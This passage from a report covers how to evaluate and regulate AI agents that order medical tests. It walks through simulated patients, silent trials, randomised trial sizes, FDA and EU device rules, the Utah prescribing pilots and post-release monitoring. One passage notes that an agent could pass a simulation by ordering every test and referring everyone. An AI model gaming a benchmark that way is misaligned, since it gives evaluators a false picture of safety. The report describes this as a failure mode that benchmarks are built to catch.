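The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering a similar sequence for medical devices that use generative AI. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes the sequence in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Developers would first benchmark the finished device, then confirm its performance by one or more of five methods, ranging from retrospective tests on real patients' data to a prospective study. The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study, but a test-ordering agent should have one because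 the earlier stages cannot show the consequences of most of the extra tests it orders.

### Simulation, records and other hospitals

Simulated patients are easy to generate, so developers have little reason to test an agent on only two high-risk cases, as happened in the diagnostic simulation described earlier. If an agent misses none of 3,000 simulated heart attacks, its miss rate in that simulator is probably below 0.1%. The developer can then make the cases harder by delaying the second troponin result, entering a wrong haemoglobin value or taking the CT scanner out of service.

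The simulated patients should include many healthy people, so that an agent cannot pass by ordering every test and referring everyone. Innolitics reports that the FDA's proposed benchmarks would count such over-escalation as a failure. The benchmarks would also test for premature closure (another name for premature commitment) and check that there are human checkpoints before irreversible actions.

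The evaluation on past records should report the items listed earlier, such as the effective sample size for each dangerous disease. If too few records match the agent's policy, the result is not evidence for or against the agent. The developer can still run a silent trial, which leaves care unchanged.

The developer should freeze the policy and its thresholds before testing them at other hospitals. These hospitals should differ in how common the disease is, how their laboratories work and which tests their doctors tend to order. So much of the existing evidence comes from Beth Israel Deaconess that a second Boston teaching hospital would add little. Ordering habits affect even a model that only makes the diagnosis, because they determine which results it receives. According to von Kleist and colleagues, researchers who know a second hospital's ordering policy can use the same estimators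 to predict how such a model would perform there.

### What a silent trial can show

In a silent trial, the agent runs on live patient data, but clinicians do not see its output and it does not affect patients' care. The FDA calls this shadow deployment.

Live data are harder to work with than stored records because each result reaches the agent only when the laboratory releases it, and doctors may not yet have written or corrected their notes. With live data, researchers can ask doctors to record why they ordered or skipped a test. This captures some of the reasons missing from stored records, which reduces unobserved confounding.

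In a silent trial, researchers record what the agent would do, but its choices don't affect care. They can then see which diseases the agent would miss by skipping tests that doctors order. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan for a man with chest pain, but the agent would have sent him home. The scan will show whether the agent would have missed a narrowed artery. But if the agent would have ordered the scan and the doctor sends him home, there is no scan to check, so researchers can't tell whether the agent's extra tests would find disease or raise false alarms.

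The missing results also cut the agent's work-ups short, because it needs each result to choose the next test. If doctors order 70% of the tests it requests at each step, the researchers can follow a four-test work-up to the end in only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%, of patients. The agent and the doctors mostly agree on these patients, so researchers learn least from them about what the agent would change.

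### Randomising some low-risk orders

Researchers can partly fill this gap by running some of the missing tests. Suppose the agent, in a silent trial of 5,000 patients, requests a second troponin test for 800 people whose doctors did not order one. With ethical approval and the patients' consent, the researchers test a random half of them. Among these 400 patients, the test detects 8 early heart attacks and gives 20 false positives.

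Each tested patient represents two of the 800 patients, so the agent's requests would have produced about 16 detected heart attacks and about 40 false alarms in the whole group. The 95% confidence interval for the number of heart attacks runs from roughly 7 to 31. Doctors' unrecorded reasons cannot bias this estimate, because the test was assigned at random. Positivity also holds by design, since every patient had a 50% chance of being tested.

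The researchers must pass on a result that could reveal a heart attack, so the trial is no longer silent for the 400 tested patients. The method suits blood tests and other low-risk orders, but it would be hard to justify for angiography or for a CT scan that the patient's doctor saw no need for.

### Supervised suggestions

In the next stage, clinicians see the agent's suggestions and approve or reject each one. Ardic describes human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than an ability of the agent. The researchers therefore have to test whether the oversight works.

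Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous suggestions in real care, so clinicians should first work through simulated cases in which some suggestions are deliberately wrong. With real patients, clinicians can write down their choices before seeing a suggestion, so that researchers can measure how often they switch and whether the switch was an improvement. Researchers should also measure how long each review takes, since a check that works with five suggestions an hour may fail with fifty.

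This stage helps find faults in how people and the agent work together, but it is usually too small to establish safety. If 300 patients go through it and none is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1%.

### What should a randomised trial measure?

A randomised trial compares patients whose doctors use the agent with patients who get usual care. Its main outcome should be missed serious diagnoses, because the greatest danger of ordering fewer tests is overlooking disease.

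| Outcome | What to count | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed serious diagnoses | Conditions on a fixed list that the first visit missed and that emerge within 30 days | Searching only the trial hospital's records |
| Time to diagnosis | Hours from arrival to the correct diagnosis | Leaving out patients who never got one |
| Tests per patient | All tests within 30 days, with scans counted separately | Stopping the count at the end of the first visit |
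| Complications | Injuries from tests and from treatment after false alarms | Counting only injuries during the test itself |
| Follow-up procedures | Biopsies, catheterizations and repeat scans within six months | Stopping at the diagnosis, as training episodes do |
| Results by patient group | All of the above by age, sex, ethnicity, frailty and kidney disease | Reporting only the average |

Researchers have to look for missed disease equally hard in both arms of the trial, or verification bias will make the arm with fewer tests appear to have less disease. They should contact every patient after 30 days and check death registers and other hospitals' records. The experts who decide whether a diagnosis was missed should not know which arm the patient was in.

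A trial large enough to show that an agent reduces testing may still be too small to show that it is safe. Suppose the number of tests per patient has a standard deviation of 3. A trial with about 565 patients per arm would then have an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of half a test per patient. But if usual care misses a serious diagnosis in 2% of patients, a trial of that size could rule out only increases of about 2.3 percentage points or more, and an increase of 2.3 points would more than double the miss rate.

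### How many patients does it take?

Suppose the researchers want to exclude a rise of 0.5 percentage points in that 2% miss rate. Unlike the miss rates among people with a disease used earlier, the 2% here is a share of all patients in the trial. If the agent and usual care are in fact equally safe, the number of patients needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the miss rate (0.02) and d is the rise to exclude (0.005). The 1.96 gives an agent that raises the miss rate by 0.5 points at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives an agent as safe as usual care an 80% chance. The trial would need about 12,300 patients per arm, or 24,600 in total. Excluding a rise of 0.25 points would take four times as many, about 49,200 per arm, and excluding a rise of 1 point would take about 3,100 per arm.

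An agent that passes the trial could still be somewhat worse than usual care. If hospitals used it for all 7.8 million US emergency visits for chest pain each year, a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the rate of missed diagnoses would mean 39,000 more of them annually. Clinicians and patients should agree on the acceptable rise before the trial starts.

Results for smaller groups will be less certain. If a tenth of the patients are frail, each arm has about 1,230 of them, which is only enough to rule out a rise of more than about 1.6 points in that group. Researchers can recruit more frail patients or accept that the trial won't fully establish whether the agent is safe for them.

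Doctors who ignore the agent can also make it look safer than it is. If following its suggestions for every patient would raise the miss rate by 0.8 percentage points, but doctors follow them for only half the patients, the measured rise may be 0.4 points. Researchers should report how often doctors followed the suggestions and look separately at the patients for whom they did.

### Randomising patients, wards or hospitals

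A trial that randomises individual patients needs the fewest participants. But the same doctor may then treat patients in both arms and apply ideas learned from the agent to the usual-care arm. Both arms also share scanners, so if the agent's extra orders lengthen the queue, patients in both arms wait longer and the comparison does not show the delay.

Randomising whole wards reduces the first problem, and randomising hospitals largely removes both. The drawback is that patients in the same ward or hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information. The number of patients has to grow by this factor:

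design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients in each ward or hospital. ICC, the intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between wards or hospitals. The table assumes an ICC of 0.002.

| What the researchers randomise | Patients per arm | Wards or hospitals per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12,300 | Not applicable |
| Wards with 500 patients each | 24,600 | 50 |
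| Hospitals with 5,000 patients each | 135,300 | 28 |

With fewer than 25 hospitals per arm, the trial could not reach its target however many patients each hospital enrolled. A sensible plan is to randomise patients first, to test whether the agent misses more disease. If it passes, a second trial can randomise hospitals to measure queues and changes in doctors' habits. If all the hospitals intend to adopt the agent, they can instead start at different times in a random order, but the analysis must then separate the agent's effect from other changes over time.

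### Reporting standards

Three checklists cover how to report these studies. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, is for small early studies in live care, such as the supervised stage, and emphasises safety and how clinicians use the system. SPIRIT-AI, from 2020, covers the protocol of a randomised trial, and its companion CONSORT-AI covers the published results. Researchers following either of these two should give the version of the AI, explain how it gets its inputs and handles poor or missing data, describe the clinician's role, and say how they will analyse its errors or have analysed them.

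The report of a trial of a test-ordering agent should also include each sequence of tests the agent requested, which requests doctors rejected, and when the agent stopped. The agent's early orders determine what information it has later, so the final diagnoses alone would not show where a work-up went wrong. Complete reporting makes a trial easier to judge but cannot make up for too few patients or poor follow-up.

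### When is a test-ordering agent a medical device?

US law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the version issued on January 29. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing.
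- It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and individual laboratory results.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include a program that uses a patient's symptoms to give a doctor a prioritised list of diagnostic tests. Some test-ordering agents fit this description closely, but small differences in what an agent does can change its status.

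| What the agent does | Likely status in the US |
|---|---|
| Ranks possible tests for a doctor who has time to review the reasons | Can be exempt |
| Names a single next test | Probably a device, though the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold |
| Uses reported ECG changes and troponin results to identify a possible heart attack | Device |
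| Reads the scan or ECG tracing itself | Device |
| Places orders without a clinician's approval | Almost certainly a device |

The FDA does not exempt software for urgent decisions from the definition of a medical device, because a doctor may not have time to review the reasons for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. An agent that looks for a heart attack in the man with chest pain would therefore be a device even if it only made suggestions.

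Learned policies may also fail the condition that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation. In another FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because doctors cannot tell exactly which information it used, whether its training and validation data were independent, or what drove each recommendation. A neural network that outputs only the name of a test would have the same problem.

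The guidance is not legally binding, and an exemption does not show that an agent is safe. A hospital that buys an exempt agent may be the first organisation outside the developer to check it, so it has at least as much reason to run a silent trial as it would with a non-exempt one.

### What changes when the agent places orders itself?

The US exemption is based on giving a doctor a recommendation to review, which an agent that places orders itself no longer does. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, suggests judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm an error could do. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), starting a clinical order set counts as taking action, which generally carries more risk than giving information. Action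 under a clinician's supervision is considered less risky than fully autonomous action. By this logic, an agent that repeats a routine cholesterol test on its own would need less evidence than one that sends patients for angiography.

These ideas are not yet rules. The FDA took comments until October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warned that formal policy could take months or years and noted that the FDA had not specified which agentic systems count as devices. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since said it will work on draft guidance for generative AI over the coming year.

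States decide who may practise medicine, so using an agent that orders tests without a clinician may require a change to state licensing rules, even if the FDA has cleared the agent.

### The rules in Europe

In the European Union, software intended to help diagnose patients is generally a medical device, whether it advises a doctor or acts alone. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An agent that investigates possible heart attacks could well belong in class III. The manufacturer has to show that it has controlled the risks, which are harder to control when the agent acts alone.

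The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. Medical devices that use AI and need independent assessment are high-risk. Taylor Wessing (2026) reported in the spring that a planned reform would keep them in that category. The reform, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed these duties and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley. The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices. The stand-alone list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so an agent that also decides who is seen first might have to meet the earlier date.

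Until then, the Medical Device Regulation is the main legal check on these agents in the EU. It may stay that way, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework for medical AI.

### Could Utah's review stages detect rare harm?

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can loosen oversight in stages, although it concerns prescriptions rather than tests. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the AI's decision afterward. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

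The table gives the chance that at least one patient would suffer a given harm before each change.

| True rate of harm | Within the first 100 patients | Within the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

These stages can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. Even if physicians found no harm in 500 patients, the true rate of harm could be as high as 0.6%, or 1.2% if their reviews caught only half the cases. A review soon after the decision would also miss a reaction that starts weeks later.

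Physicians would have to review about 3,000 patients without finding harm to rule out a harm rate of one in 1,000, by the rule of three. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If physicians reviewed only 10% of patients, the system would have to handle about 30,000 before they had reviewed 3,000.

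The thresholds seem reasonable for acne creams because serious harm is unlikely, but they would be far too low for an agent that investigates chest pain. Among 500 patients, a 2% miss rate would produce about 10 missed diagnoses and a 2.5% rate would produce 12 or 13, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator should base the number of patients on the harm it wants to exclude. Before it loosens review, it should require good results as well as a certain number of cases.

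The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) also objected to the process in a letter, arguing that every prescription renewal needs a clinical reassessment and complaining that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Hooper Lundy reports that the state's AI office says the incidents reported so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. That assessment is mildly reassuring, but it relies on comparisons that Doctronic itself submitted.

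### Monitoring after release

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. According to Crowell & Moring, the monitoring could include repeating the original benchmarks, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for changes in patients or data that could degrade performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device makers, supports this trade because a study before release tests one version at one time, while monitoring can continue for as long as the device is in use. The trade would also save device makers money.

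This is a poor trade for test-ordering agents because reviewing the records may not reveal a disease the agent missed by skipping a test. The hospital also needs to check whether patients return, go to another hospital or die, and to run a small random sample of the skipped tests, as described earlier.

Even with good follow-up, a hospital may take months to notice a problem. Suppose it treats 1,000 patients a month and the miss rate rises from 2% to 3%, or from about 20 missed diagnoses a month to 30. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the monthly count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means at least 34. The chance of that in any one month is about one in four, so the alarm would take about four months on average. By then, about 40 more patients would have had a diagnosis missed than at the old rate. A chart that adds up small excesses from month to month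 would usually detect the rise sooner.

### Retraining and updates

A retrained policy can make new mistakes even if its average score improves. Before using it, the hospital should run it silently beside the old version and have clinicians review the cases where the two disagree. The hospital should do the same when an outside company updates the agent's language model, because the update can change which tests the agent orders. The contract should require the company to give notice of updates and let the hospital keep using the version it has tested.

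In the US, a developer can get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

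Such a plan could cover yearly retraining on data from recent patients if the developer specifies the evaluation data and the highest acceptable miss rate in advance. It probably could not cover a change from suggesting tests to ordering them, because that would change the device's intended use.

### Responsibility and withdrawal

Whoever could have prevented an error should be responsible for it. The developer should be responsible for faults in the policy, and the hospital for using the agent on unsuitable patients or failing to monitor it. A clinician can fairly be held responsible for an order only if they had the time and information to judge it. When an agent places orders alone, no clinician has made that judgement, so the developer and the hospital should share the liability.

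Similarly, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and bars its terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. A revised EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software as well as physical products.

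Nolla's permission lasts 12 months unless the state extends it. Hospitals could copy this, so that an agent's use ends by default unless someone can show it is still safe. They should also decide in advance what would end its use sooner, such as a serious injury caused by the policy, a miss rate above the agreed limit or an unannounced change to the underlying model. Someone on duty needs the authority to switch the agent off at any hour, and staff need enough practice to order tests without it.

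When a hospital withdraws the agent, some patients will be partway through a work-up. A clinician has to take over each case, including any pending laboratory results. If a faulty version had been ending work-ups too early, the hospital also has to trace the patients who were sent home and offer them the tests they missed.
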